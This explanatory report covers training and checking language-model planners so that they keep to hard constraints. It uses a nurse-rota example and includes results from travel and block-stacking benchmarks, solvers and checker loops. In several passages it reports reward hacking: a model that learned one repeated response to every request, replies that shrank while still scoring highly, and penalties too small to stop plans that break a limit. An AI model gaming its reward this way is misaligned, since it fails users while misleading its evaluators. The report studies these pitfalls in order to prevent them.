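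The researchers built a score in two parts. A plan first has to pass checks on format and common sense, including opening hours and the order of events, so that an invalid plan can't outscore a valid one. Plans that pass earn further points for general quality and for matching the user's preferences. To set the weights, 203 travel experts judged 1,468 pairs of plans that had all passed the checks, and three experts judged each pair. The finished score agreed with the majority of experts 60.3% of the time. For comparison, two experts agreed with each other only about 72% of the time.

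They then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, in several ways. In the last method, the model writes a group of plans for each request and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The table shows how often its plans passed both checks on requests with a fixed list of preferences. This rate is the product of the two published pass rates. The table also shows how often experts preferred GPT-5.4's plan when both models' plans had passed.

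| Training of Qwen3-14B | Plans that passed both checks | Experts preferred GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 70.1% |
| Example plans | 77% | 54.9% |
| Its own best plans | 79% | 50.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on the score | 80% | 47.7% |

Training on examples produced most of the improvement in both columns. The last step may have improved quality a little more, but Qu and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, so the small differences could be due to chance.

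In a live trial with about 540,000 itineraries, users accepted 16.1% of the trained model's plans, compared with 7.35% from the commercial model Trip.com had used before. This is the strongest evidence here that training can produce plans people want, because the users were planning real trips. The trial doesn't show how much the experts' preferences contributed, because it had no version trained only on examples and users would also accept a plan more readily if it had fewer errors.

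Users' acceptance wasn't part of the training either. Even the experts' judgements had only a limited influence, because the researchers trained on the parts of the score that fixed rules can compute. They left out the parts that a language model scores, fearing that the planner would learn to raise those scores instead of serving the traveller. But for requests in users' own words, systems' rankings by the rules alone were almost unrelated to their rankings by the full score.

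Scoring by rules doesn't prevent the problem either. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on TravelPlanner's original scoring, which gave partial credit for easy constraints. The model's score rose steadily while it learned to give the same response to every request. The researchers fixed this by checking each hard constraint only if the related easy one was met.

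Other recent work with real users suggests that DPO may add little once a model has had other training. *Generative Spatiotemporal Intent Sequence Recommendation via Implicit Reasoning in Amap* (2026) describes a system that suggests what users of a Chinese map service may want to do next. Before preference training, its first suggestion was correct 62.6% of the time. A version of DPO designed for the system raised this to 62.7%, and ordinary DPO lowered it to 62.1%.

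Inferring preferences from behaviour is also difficult. In *Behavior2Trip* (2026), models have to do this from a record of a traveller's past actions. On the hardest tasks, an agent built for the purpose satisfied every requirement in 5.0% of cases, and GPT-4.1, an older general model, did so in 0.5%. Meeting the user's preferences became the main obstacle as the tasks got harder. When a language model judged the same agent's plans more leniently, 74.3% passed, so the result depends heavily on how strictly one defines a match.

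All these systems plan for one user at a time. Cheng and colleagues, who built GroupTravelBench, found no existing training method that draws out several people's preferences, negotiates between them and aims for a fair result. If a home-care service trains its model only on the dispatcher's comparisons of rotas, the model will learn her preferences and will reflect the nurses' and patients' wishes only as far as she considers them.

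## Can a model be taught to keep to constraints?

Training can make a language model break constraints much less often. In one experiment, it raised the share of TravelPlanner trips that a small open model got fully right from 2.2% to 56.1%. But results depend heavily on the reward, the score that training tries to raise, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to break rules.

### When breaking a rule pays

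Suppose the home-care service gives a plan one point for each patient who gets the nurse they want and subtracts a penalty g if a nurse works more than 210 minutes. Sending A to P1, P2 and P3 meets both preferences but breaks the limit, so it scores 2 − g. Either valid allocation from the earlier example scores 1. The invalid plan scores higher whenever g is below 1, and a model trained on this score will then learn to produce it.

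The simplest remedy is a larger penalty. Any g above 1 would work here, but in general g has to exceed the most that a violation can add to the preference score. If one overlong day could satisfy five more patients than any valid plan, g would have to be above 5. When a reward model supplies the preference scores, that maximum may be unknown.

Making g very large also has a drawback. In group-based training, such as the method Qu and colleagues used for Trip.com, the training signal for a plan is the difference between its score and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group also contains a valid plan that sends A to P3 and P4 and disappoints both P1 and P2.

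| Plan | Score | Signal if g = 3 | Signal if g = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal, both preferences honoured | 2 − g | −1.22 | −1.41 |
| Valid, one preference honoured | 1 | +1.22 | +0.72 |
| Valid, no preference honoured | 0 | 0.00 | +0.70 |

With the larger penalty, the two valid plans receive almost the same signal. As long as its groups still contain illegal days, the model learns to avoid such days but learns little about what the patients want.

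The reward also has to measure whether a plan meets its goal, because a rota with no visits breaks no limit on working hours. *LIFT* (2026) shows what happens without such a measure in a model trained to follow writing instructions. A program calculated the reward by checking the constraints, but it did not check whether the response answered the question. Over 390 training steps, the median response shrank from 114 words to 18. By the end, 38% of the responses had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

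### Letting training set the penalty

Instead of guessing g, a developer can state a limit and let the training find the penalty that enforces it. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, do this for harmful chatbot responses. Ideally, they would maximise people's preference score r while keeping a cost c at or below zero for every response the model might give. They consider that too hard to solve with neural networks, so they follow earlier work and limit the average cost. The training then maximises the average of

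r(q, y) − λc(q, y)

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The multiplier λ does the same job as g, but it changes during training:

new λ = old λ + s × (measured average cost)

where s is a step size and λ stays between zero and a fixed maximum. The procedure has four steps.

1. Ordinary DPO trains a model on pairs that show which response people prefer.
2. With λ held fixed, a second round of DPO trains on pairs that show which response is more harmful. The first model supplies the information about preferences, so this method needs two trained models where several earlier ones need three.
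3. The new model writes sample responses, and people label them safe or unsafe. The labels give an estimate of the average cost.
4. The update rule changes λ, and the process returns to the second step.

Suppose the home-care service will tolerate overlong days in 5% of its plans. An illegal plan then has a constraint value of 0.95 and a valid one −0.05, so the illegal plan's advantage is 1 − λ. If λ starts at 0.5, the illegal plan scores higher and the model overloads A every day. With a step size of 0.5, λ rises to 0.975, which is still too low, and then to 1.45, where the valid plan scores higher.

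Limiting only the average cost is a serious weakness for planning. If the cost is A's minutes minus 210, the 240-minute day has a cost of 30 and the day with only P1 and P3 has a cost of −30. A model that alternated between them would have an average cost of zero and satisfy the constraint, even though every second rota was illegal. Counting violations instead of minutes stops legal rotas from offsetting illegal ones. But the theory assumes that some model can stay strictly below the limit, so the limit must allow at least a small share of violations.

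Du and colleagues prove that the average violation can come arbitrarily close to zero, given enough training rounds and enough data covering the possible responses. Their experiments used a 7-billion-parameter chat model and included no planning tasks. The main version fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which amounts to choosing a penalty by hand. A version that adjusted λ did significantly better after less than an hour of further training. A planning system could use this approach more easily than a chatbot, because a program can add up the minutes in a plan without asking people or estimating harm.

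### Counting preferences only after the constraints

A third remedy is a gate, which withholds the points for preferences until a plan meets its hard constraints. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TourPlanner*, use the reward

R = R_hard + w(h) × R_soft, where w(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−28(h − 0.75)))

and h measures how well the plan satisfies the hard constraints. The weight w on preferences is about 0.001 when h is 0.5, exactly 0.5 when h is 0.75 and almost 1 when h is 1.

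The nurses' day has three hard constraints: A must treat P3, and each of the two nurses has a limit on hours. The overloaded day meets two of them. If h and R_hard are both the share of constraints met, w is 0.09 and the illegal plan scores 0.67 + 0.09 × 2, or about 0.84, against 2.00 for a valid one. The gate works here, but it is less safe when there are more constraints. In a plan with ten constraints and one violation, h is 0.9 and w is 0.985, so the illegal plan scores 2.87 and again outscores the valid one. A strict gate, which opens only when every constraint is met, would prevent this.

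In the experiment, several language-model agents drafted an itinerary together, and a smaller model then refined it. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of training the smaller model, one with the gate and one with a plain sum of the two rewards. The rationality checks in the table cover things such as visiting times, repeated attractions and budget.

| Itinerary | Passed all rationality checks | Distance between stops, relative to a real trip | Final pass rate |
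|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 89.4% | 2.21 | 55.4% |
| Refined by the untrained model | 81.3% | 2.59 | 47.1% |
| Refined after training on the sum | 67.9% | 1.91 | 47.5% |
| Refined after training with the gate | 88.7% | 2.15 | 56.1% |

The plain sum produced the most compact routes, but nearly a third of its itineraries failed a rationality check, the same trade-off as in the nurse example. The gate avoided this trade-off, though its final pass rate was less than one point higher than that of the drafts. The gate mainly improved quality, raising the share of plans that outdid a real itinerary from 24.1% to 30.2%, compared with 29.3% for the plain sum.

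A gate can also leave a model stuck on the first stage of scoring. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* describes a model that gave every TravelPlanner request the same response, and traces this behaviour to a gate in the original scoring, which counted no hard constraints until all the easy ones had passed. The researchers believe the model had learned that calling one tool in a particular way ended the conversation and reliably earned a high reward. If none of a model's early plans passes a strict gate, however, the preferences contribute nothing to its training.

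*DeepTravel* (Ning, 2025) stores the model's failures so that the model can practise on them again. Its reward works in stages, checking times and places before details. In a three-month online test, 82% of its itineraries were accurate.

### CARL

Penalties and gates change what a plan earns, but the model may still pay little attention to the constraints in the request, as Xie and colleagues' attribution scores suggested. *CARL*, short for Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning, rewards a model for letting the constraints influence its output. The reward is

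R = R_task + α · KL

R_task is 1 if a checking program accepts the plan and 0 if it doesn't. According to *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a fully correct plan on TravelPlanner has to pass 13 kinds of check. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the model's probabilities when it reads the whole request differ from its probabilities when the constraints are missing. The weight α was 0.001 in the main experiments.

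For the nurses, one round of training would go as follows.

1. The model reads the request, including the 210-minute limit, and writes eight plans.
2. The checking program gives each plan a 1 or a 0.
3. The model reads the request again without the limit and calculates how likely it would have been to write the same eight plans. This is quick because it doesn't write any new ones.
4. Training favours the plans that passed and, through the KL term, larger differences between the two sets of probabilities. A separate penalty limits how far the model moves from its original version.

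Suppose the model is about to name a nurse for P2. It would write "B" with probability 0.5 without the limit and 0.9 with it. For that word, KL is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the limit didn't change these probabilities, KL would be zero.

The method can also be used with DPO. The preferred plan is a correct one that the model wrote when shown the constraints, and the rejected plan is one it wrote without seeing them. On block-stacking problems, this raised accuracy to 53.8%, compared with 51.4% for DPO on ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect plans. Accuracy began to fall when the number of pairs reached 3,200, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety. Training may also count a valid plan as the rejected one, because a model that hasn't seen the 210-minute limit may still split the work evenly.

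For the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 45 TravelPlanner requests and tested it on 180 others. The prompt contained all the travel information, so the model didn't have to search. Training lasted 300 steps of 64 requests each, so each of the 45 requests came up more than 400 times. For block-stacking, they used 100 problems for training and 500 for testing. The figures are percentages of plans.

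| Qwen3-8B | Block-stacking, correct | Trips meeting all commonsense constraints | Trips meeting all the user's requirements | Trips fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.2 | 7.8 | 27.8 | 2.2 |
| Trained on example plans | 14.2 | 25.0 | 14.4 | 8.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement training | 73.8 | 74.4 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| CARL | 77.2 | 81.7 | 59.4 | 56.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement training uses R_task alone. Training on examples did poorly in *CARL*, which suggests two reasons: the examples give an answer without the reasoning behind it, and they show only one of several good plans. Qu and colleagues note that a small edit can make a feasible itinerary invalid, so imitating good plans may not carry over to new requests. In their tests, though, example plans produced most of the improvement. The small number of examples in *CARL* may explain part of the difference.

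The researchers also changed one part of the method at a time, mostly on block-stacking.

- **What to remove from the request.** Removing the goal instead of the constraints gave 70.4%, which is worse than ordinary reinforcement training. The benefit therefore doesn't come from comparing just any two versions of a request.
- **More practice instead.** Sixteen plans per problem instead of eight raised ordinary training only to 75.0% and took about 66% more time. The KL term took about 10% more.
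- **The weight α.** Values from 0.001 to 0.005 all beat ordinary training. At 0.01, accuracy fell far below it.
- **How to measure the difference.** Replacing KL with a squared difference caused training to collapse, and accuracy ended at 0.2%.

### How much CARL shows

The KL term rewards a model for reacting to a constraint, even if the reaction is wrong. Suppose that, on reading the 210-minute limit, a second model lowers its probability of writing "B" from 0.5 to 0.1. This makes it more likely to overload A, yet its KL is also 0.37. Only the task reward distinguishes the two models. When the researchers reversed 20% of the task rewards at random, accuracy on block-stacking fell from 77.2% to 56.4%. Ordinary training with the same errors did worse, at 50.2%, but an operator who trains a model with the KL term still needs a reliable checking program.

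Attribution scores for constraints rose after training, and models with higher scores did better. But the KL term directly rewards the kind of influence these scores measure, so comparing success rates is more informative. On TravelPlanner, ordinary reinforcement training added 77 correct plans out of 180, and the KL term added 20 more. A different 8-billion-parameter model, a version of Llama, reached a success rate of only 11.7% with the full method.

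Much of the improvement probably came from learning TravelPlanner's fixed rules. The training reward came from the benchmark's own scoring program, and the commonsense rules are the same for every request, so a model can learn from the reward, without being told, that repeating a restaurant fails. Ordinary training raised the share of trips that met all the commonsense rules from 7.8% to 74.4%. The share that met all the user's requirements, which change with each request, rose much less, from 27.8% to 48.9%. The KL term did raise this second share, by a further 10.5 points.

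The training and test requests also came from the same benchmark. On TripCraft, a harder travel benchmark with public-transport timetables and events, the TravelPlanner-trained model got 1.1% of its plans fully right, compared with none before training. The block-stacking model succeeded on 21.1% of household tasks in ALFWorld, slightly below the untrained model's 21.9%. These results give little support to the researchers' conclusion that the model has learned a general awareness of constraints.

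More varied training may transfer better. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated tasks of more than 30 types, including shift scheduling, emergency response and production, each with a checklist for scoring. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 of these tasks. Its share of fully correct TravelPlanner plans rose from 28.9% to 46.9%, and on another travel benchmark, ChinaTravel, it rose from 50.9% to 58.4%. Training on a similar number of tasks that people had written from scratch raised the TravelPlanner figure only to 33.9%.

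An earlier batch of about 1,000 generated tasks brought no clear gain. Zhao and colleagues suspect that those tasks allowed too many different answers and gave too much credit for partly correct ones. They later favoured tasks with a definite best solution. Such tasks may suit the nurses' hours better than their preferences, since there is no agreed ranking of the two valid allocations.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that inattention to constraints is the main problem for stronger models. Zhao and colleagues sorted failed plans by their main fault. Wrong calculations or assignments accounted for 61% to 84% of failures, depending on the model, and omitted constraints for 4% to 20%. If a model applies the 210-minute limit but adds 90, 60 and 90 incorrectly, giving the limit more influence won't correct the sum.

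After CARL training, 79 of the 180 TravelPlanner plans still failed, and 73 of those broke at least one of the user's own requirements. In the same paper's comparison, a system that paired GPT-4 with a solver had a 93.3% success rate, even though it also had to gather the travel information itself.

### Corrections in the prompt

Many operators use commercial models they can't retrain in this way. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) presents localised in-context learning (L-ICL), which leaves the model unchanged and adds corrections to its instructions.

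The prompt divides planning into small operations, such as listing the actions available now, and describes each one. As it plans, the model writes out the result of each operation. A program then finds the first illegal action in the plan, works out what the model should have written at that point, and adds this to the prompt as an example. The program ignores later errors because every step after an illegal action starts from a situation that could never arise.

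If the model sent A to P1 and P3 and then to P2, the correction would read something like "A has worked 180 minutes, P2 needs 60: available nurses, B". After a set of training problems, the prompt stays fixed and the model plans without help from the checking program.

Kumar and Cohen tested this with DeepSeek V3 on 100 new problems in each of five puzzle domains. They call a plan valid if it contains no illegal action, even if it stops before the goal, so the last column is closer to what an operator would mean by "valid". The figures are percentages.

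| Domain | Best alternative, no illegal action | L-ICL before corrections, no illegal action | L-ICL after 60 training problems, no illegal action | L-ICL after 60 training problems, also reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-room grid | 59 | 40 | 89 | 89 |
| Maze | 7 | 20 | 40 | 21 |
| Sokoban grid without boxes | 25 | 21 | 63 | 49 |
| Sokoban with one box | 36 | 19 | 46 | 20 |
| Block-stacking | 51 | 50 | 68 | 66 |

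The corrections reduced illegal actions in every domain. In the two-room grid, about 2,000 characters of corrections worked far better than 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems, which got the model to the goal only 9% of the time. Most of a complete solution consists of steps the model could already do. The method also worked with newer models. On a version of the maze without a drawn map, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 10% to 76%.

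Correcting single steps helps less when a legal action ruins the rest of the plan. In Sokoban with one box, more than half of the plans with no illegal actions still failed to reach the goal. An example can show that a push is legal without showing that the box will be stuck three moves later. Huang and colleagues similarly distinguished judging a step from judging what remains reachable.

The corrections also have to be right. In a maze test with Claude Haiku 4.5, 57% of plans had no illegal action when the corrections were accurate, compared with 36% when random errors replaced half of them. When a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supplied the corrections instead of a program, the figure was 35%. An operator therefore still needs a program that can check each step, at least while building the prompt. Kumar and Cohen say their results don't establish whether the method would work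 on tasks with less clear rules, such as a dispatcher's request to give A "her regulars if you can".

### Why no single plan is guaranteed

All these methods change how often a model writes an illegal plan, but none of them makes such a plan impossible. Even the ideal planner in the derivation of DPO only multiplies a plan's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the plan's score, and this factor stays above zero for any finite penalty.

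Suppose the original model writes only the illegal day and one valid allocation, and writes the illegal day twice as often. After ideal training, the ratio of illegal to valid plans is 2 × exp((1 − g)/β). With β = 0.5 and g = 3, about one plan in 28 is illegal. With g = 5, it is about one in 1,500. Real training only approximates this, and illegal plans may be much more common for requests unlike those in the training data, as the TripCraft result suggests. Corrections in the prompt don't rule out illegal plans either, because the model still chooses each step by probability.

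A low violation rate also doesn't show which plans break the constraints. If a service made 250 rotas a year and 99% were valid, it should expect two or three illegal ones, which might look as convincing as the others.

Training is still useful to a service that checks every plan and requests another when one fails. If each attempt succeeded independently, a model that was right 2.2% of the time would need about 45 attempts on average to produce a valid plan, while one that was right 56.1% of the time would need fewer than two. The assurance that a plan is valid comes from the check, which can add up A's minutes in the finished rota however the model was trained.

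## What do solvers and checkers guarantee?

A solver or a programmed checker can guarantee that a plan satisfies the constraints as written, given the data supplied. This is stronger than a pass rate because it applies to every plan the system returns. The guarantee doesn't cover rules that nobody wrote down or inaccurate data, such as a visit that takes longer than the records show.

Two designs provide this guarantee. In the first, the language model formalises the request and a solver finds the plan. In the second, the model proposes plans, and checkers reject the faulty ones and give reasons. The designs differ most when a request is impossible, because a complete solver can prove that no plan exists, while a model's repeated failure to find one doesn't prove this.

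### The nurses' day as a formal problem

In the formal version of the home-care example, each patient has a variable, a₁ to a₄, that is 1 if nurse A makes the visit and 0 if nurse B does, so every patient gets exactly one nurse. Three constraints remain.

| Rule | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Only A may treat P3 | a₃ = 1 |
| A works at most 210 minutes | 90a₁ + 60a₂ + 90a₃ + 60a₄ ≤ 210 |
| B works at most 210 minutes | 90(1 − a₁) + 60(1 − a₂) + 90(1 − a₃) + 60(1 − a₄) ≤ 210 |

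An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is the usual tool for problems that mix yes-or-no choices with arithmetic. It starts with the values that the constraints force. Here a₃ must be 1, which leaves A with 120 minutes. If the solver tries a₁ = 1, A has only 30 minutes left, so P2 and P4 must go to B, who then works 120 minutes. This plan satisfies every constraint, so the solver returns it. Five of the 16 possible allocations are valid.

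Now suppose the dispatcher insists on A for both P1 and P2, which adds a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1. A's total is then 240 + 60a₄, which exceeds 210 whatever the value of a₄. The solver has proved that no plan exists, and it can return the constraints that conflict:

- A visits P1
- A visits P2
- A visits P3
- A works at most 210 minutes

B's limit isn't part of the conflict. Dropping any one of these four constraints makes the problem solvable, and no smaller group of constraints conflicts. Solvers don't always find the smallest set, and a longer list is harder to act on. Even with the smallest set, the dispatcher still has to decide what to change. Two of the constraints are wishes, one concerns qualifications and one is a legal limit, but the solver treats them all alike unless someone has marked the difference.

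### Solving travel requests

*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to TravelPlanner. The language model first breaks the request into steps in English, such as making the last journey fall on the final day. It then translates each step into Python code. The code looks up flights, hotels and prices and passes the constraints to Z3, an SMT solver. The prompt contains three worked examples written by people.

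The table shows what happened to the 1,000 test requests, all of which have a solution. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| System | Correct plan | Wrong plan | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, with all the information | 44 | 956 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with the solver | 902 | 13 | 85 |
| Claude 3 Opus with the solver | 939 | 15 | 46 |
| Mistral-Large with the solver | 678 | 21 | 301 |

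The solver greatly raised the success rate and also changed how the system failed. GPT-4 alone always produced a plan, but the plan was nearly always wrong. With the solver, most failures left the traveller with no plan, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. Even Mistral-Large, which was much worse at writing the code, delivered only 21 wrong plans.

The wrong plans don't contradict the guarantee, because errors in the formalisation can produce them. Such errors can also produce a "no plan" result. In the same study, only 1.3% of requests failed because the solver reached its 30-minute limit, so timeouts explain few of the missing plans.

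Having GPT-4 summarise the request in a fixed format before writing anything else raised its success on the test set to 97.0%. When another model paraphrased the prompts anew for each of 180 requests, GPT-4 succeeded on 86.7%, compared with 93.3% for the original wording.

Hao and colleagues also tried the method on four other kinds of problem, with 25 cases each. The prompt contained one travel example and a short description of the new task. The system found the best possible plan in 92% of cases for picking blocks, 92% for dividing work among robots, 100% for finding a short route through ten cities and 72% for routing a warehouse robot. Both wrong answers in the block task occurred because the code didn't require the chosen blocks to be different, so the solver picked the same high-scoring blocks more than once.

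### Repairing impossible requests

When no plan exists, the system passes the conflicting constraints to the language model. The model can look up more information before it suggests a change, such as a larger budget or another destination. The user accepts or refuses, the model edits the code, and the solver tries again.

To test this, the researchers wrote 39 impossible requests for international trips at Christmas and altered 12 TravelPlanner requests so that they had no solution. The Christmas requests included constraints absent from the worked examples, such as non-stop flights and particular airlines. The model could formalise these constraints with only a few lines of description in the prompt. One simulated user agreed to every suggestion, and each of the others refused to change one particular constraint, such as the budget. The figures are the percentages of requests that ended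 in a feasible plan, averaged over the users.

| Method | Christmas trips (39) | TravelPlanner (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, up to 20 rounds | 81.6 | 91.7 |
| Full method, up to 10 rounds | 78.6 | 85.0 |
| Users only agree or disagree, without explaining | 70.8 | 70.9 |
| Model doesn't see the conflicting constraints | 63.7 | 80.0 |
| No solver | 25.2 | 25.0 |

Showing the model the conflict helped, though by only 5 points on the smaller set. It often needed several rounds, probably because 27 of the 39 Christmas requests had more than one fault, and fixing one can expose the next. The comparison with the version that had no solver is not entirely fair, because that version had only one round to list its suggestions.

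Success here means only that a plan exists after the changes. A real traveller might decide the changed trip was no longer worth taking. Even with 20 rounds, simulated users who wouldn't raise their budget got a Christmas plan 61.5% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the simulated user who accepted every suggestion.

### Formalising without worked examples

In later work from the same group, Hao, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *Planning Anything with Rigor*, removed the task-specific examples. Their system, LLMFP, treats planning as constrained optimisation:

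minimise f(x), subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0

Here x is the list of decisions. For the nurses, x is (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄), h is the rule about P3, and g is each nurse's minutes minus 210. With the unequal penalties from the earlier example, f(x) is 3(1 − a₁) + (1 − a₂).

The language model works in five stages. It defines the goal, decisions and constraints, lists every variable the program will need, writes the code, puts the solver's result into a readable form, and reviews its own work. If the review finds a fault, the model redoes the faulty stage and continues from there, up to five times. To find implicit constraints, the model checks how one decision in each pair might limit the other.

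The table shows how often each system found the best plan, in per cent.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | o1-preview alone | LLMFP with GPT-4o | LLMFP with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing shifts for two weeks at the lowest cost | 2.6 | 47.6 | 92.2 | 88.7 |
| Supplying cafés with coffee | 0.8 | 25.9 | 64.7 | 80.5 |
| Choosing which plants to close | 0.0 | 4.8 | 70.7 | 48.2 |
| Dividing work among robots | 0.0 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
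| Routing a warehouse robot | 0.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 90.0 |
| Four tasks with sequences of actions, average | 32.0 | 68.1 | 87.5 | 91.8 |

The paper reports overall averages of 83.7% with GPT-4o and 86.8% with Claude, but its figures for the nine tasks average about one percentage point lower.

The shift-staffing task is the closest to a home-care rota. When any plan that met the constraints counted as a success, whatever its cost, o1-preview reached 92.6% on this task by itself, while LLMFP with GPT-4o stayed at 92.2%, so the solver's contribution was to find the cheapest schedule. Across the first five tasks, LLMFP still led on this more lenient measure, by 86.4% to 68.1%.

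### Checkers that reject with reasons

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed the second design in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The language model generates a candidate plan, and a set of checkers, called critics, test whether it is good enough.

1. The model reads the request and writes a candidate plan.
2. A format checker makes sure the other checkers can read it.
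3. Each of the other checkers tests the plan against its own constraints.
4. If any checker rejects the plan, a controller combines the reasons into one message, and the model tries again.
5. The system returns a plan once every checker for a hard constraint accepts it. After a fixed number of rounds without success, it gives up.

For the nurses, the model might first send A to P1, P2 and P3. The hours checker rejects this plan because A would work 240 minutes. The model then moves P3 to B, which gives each nurse 150 minutes, but the qualifications checker rejects the plan because B may not treat P3. On the third attempt, the model gives P1 and P3 to A, and both checkers accept. If the dispatcher had insisted on A for both P1 and P2, the model could have alternated between the first two plans until the rounds ran out.

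The checkers make the loop sound but not complete, since they can approve only plans that the model proposes. Kambhampati and colleagues illustrate this with an older version of GPT-4. Within 15 rounds, the loop solved 82% of ordinary block-stacking problems. When misleading names replaced the familiar ones, it solved about 10%, because the model seldom proposed a plausible plan.

In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested the loop on TravelPlanner and three tasks from Natural Plan. They allowed ten rounds, so the model wrote at most ten plans per request. The figures are percentages of requests.

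| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with checkers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

The system's 25.0% on TravelPlanner is far below the solver's result, but in the other 75% of cases it returned no plan rather than a bad one. The checkers were the benchmark's own scoring code, so the system couldn't return a plan that the benchmark would mark wrong. An operator in a new field would have to write the checkers first.

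The LLM-Modulo loop succeeds much more often with a stronger model. Hao and colleagues report a 65% success rate on TravelPlanner for the loop with o1-preview, compared with 10% for o1-preview alone.

The content of the checkers' messages matters too. When the smaller GPT-4o mini scheduled meetings, giving it one reason a time didn't work helped more than saying only that it didn't work, and about as much as listing every reason. On TravelPlanner, Gundawar and colleagues removed options the checkers had already ruled out, such as a hotel with too long a minimum stay, from later prompts. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, so part of its difficulty was that it repeated bad choices.

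The evolutionary search in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* also uses a program to evaluate whole plans, but it keeps many candidates and improves them over several generations. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that this method had a success rate above 98% on TravelPlanner and Natural Plan with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A two-stage version tries a faster model first and uses a stronger one for the hard cases.

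This takes many more model calls than Gundawar and colleagues' loop. For example, a population of 20 plans over ten generations would require about 200 plans from the model, while the loop allows ten. The number of attempts may therefore explain much of the difference in success. More attempts don't reduce validity if the evaluator is correct, but if it misses some errors, they make it more likely that an invalid plan will pass.

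### Robot tasks with continuous quantities

A nurse either visits a patient or doesn't, but a robot can put a block down at any of infinitely many positions. *Trust the PRoC3S* (Curtis, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) combines the two designs for tasks like the robot's. The language model writes a short program that fixes the order of the actions and gives a range for each number it leaves open. A second program draws random values from those ranges and runs each resulting plan in a physics simulator to test whether the robot can reach, whether it hits anything, whether its grip holds and whether objects stay where it puts them.

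In one example, the robot has to put a green block in a bowl. The model writes a program that picks up the block and places it near the centre of the bowl, but leaves the exact offset open. Every sample fails because an orange block sits on top of the green one. The system reports to the model that the gripper collided with the orange block during the first action, and the model writes a new program that moves the orange block away first.

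Curtis and colleagues ran ten simulated tasks ten times each with GPT-4. PRoC3S succeeded in 60% to 90% of the runs, depending on the task, and in 73% overall. Without feedback, it averaged 46%. A method that used feedback but had the model choose the numbers itself averaged 32%. PRoC3S's average planning time ranged from 20 seconds for drawing an arrow to 12 minutes for packing household objects into a small area.

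On a real robot arm, 14 of 20 runs succeeded. The system found no plan in one of the six failures. In the other five, the plan passed every test in the simulator, but the robot then lost its grip or hit something.

The method guarantees neither soundness nor completeness, as Curtis and colleagues acknowledge. The simulator can detect collisions involving the arm, but it doesn't test whether the lines on the table form a star, so the system assumes that the model's program achieves the goal. Random sampling can also miss a solution that exists. If one value in a thousand works, there is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that 1,000 independent samples will all miss it.

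### What the guarantee covers

The designs therefore justify different conclusions, both when they return a plan and when they don't.

| Design | If it returns a plan | If it returns none |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solver that finishes | The plan satisfies every constraint in the formal problem | No plan satisfies them all |
| Complete solver that runs out of time | – | Nothing follows |
| Model with correct programmed checkers | The plan satisfies every constraint that has a checker | The model didn't find a plan in the rounds allowed |
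| Random sampling in a simulator | The plan broke no tested constraint in the simulator | No sampled plan passed |
| Model with a language model as judge | The judge approved the plan | The judge approved none |

A solver's guarantee covers only the problem as written. This is a serious limitation because the solver can return any solution the written constraints allow, including one that is impossible in practice. When LLMFP formalised the coffee problem, the language model had to state that shipped amounts can't be negative. Without that constraint, the cheapest solution could include negative deliveries, which reduce the total cost. A person filling in a delivery sheet would not make this mistake. The solver can't check whether the formal problem matches the user's request.

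A solver's guarantee to a home-care service also holds only for the data supplied. In one of the five valid allocations, A visits P2, P3 and P4 and works 210 minutes, which is exactly her limit. If any of those visits overruns by a minute, she exceeds it, even though the solver made no error. The service can guard against this by requiring the plan to stay legal when every visit takes 10% longer. A's total then becomes 231 minutes, and the solver rejects that allocation. It also rejects the one that leaves A with only P3, because B's total would be 231 minutes. The guarantee for the three remaining allocations covers visits that run up to 10% longer than planned.

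No margin helps if the records are wrong. Hao and colleagues warn that their system can't recognise incorrect or unsafe information in its database.

### Programs and language models as judges

Early evidence on language models as judges was discouraging. Kambhampati and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4 had to colour a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. Current models are much stronger, so these experiments are poor evidence of how well a model would check a rota today.

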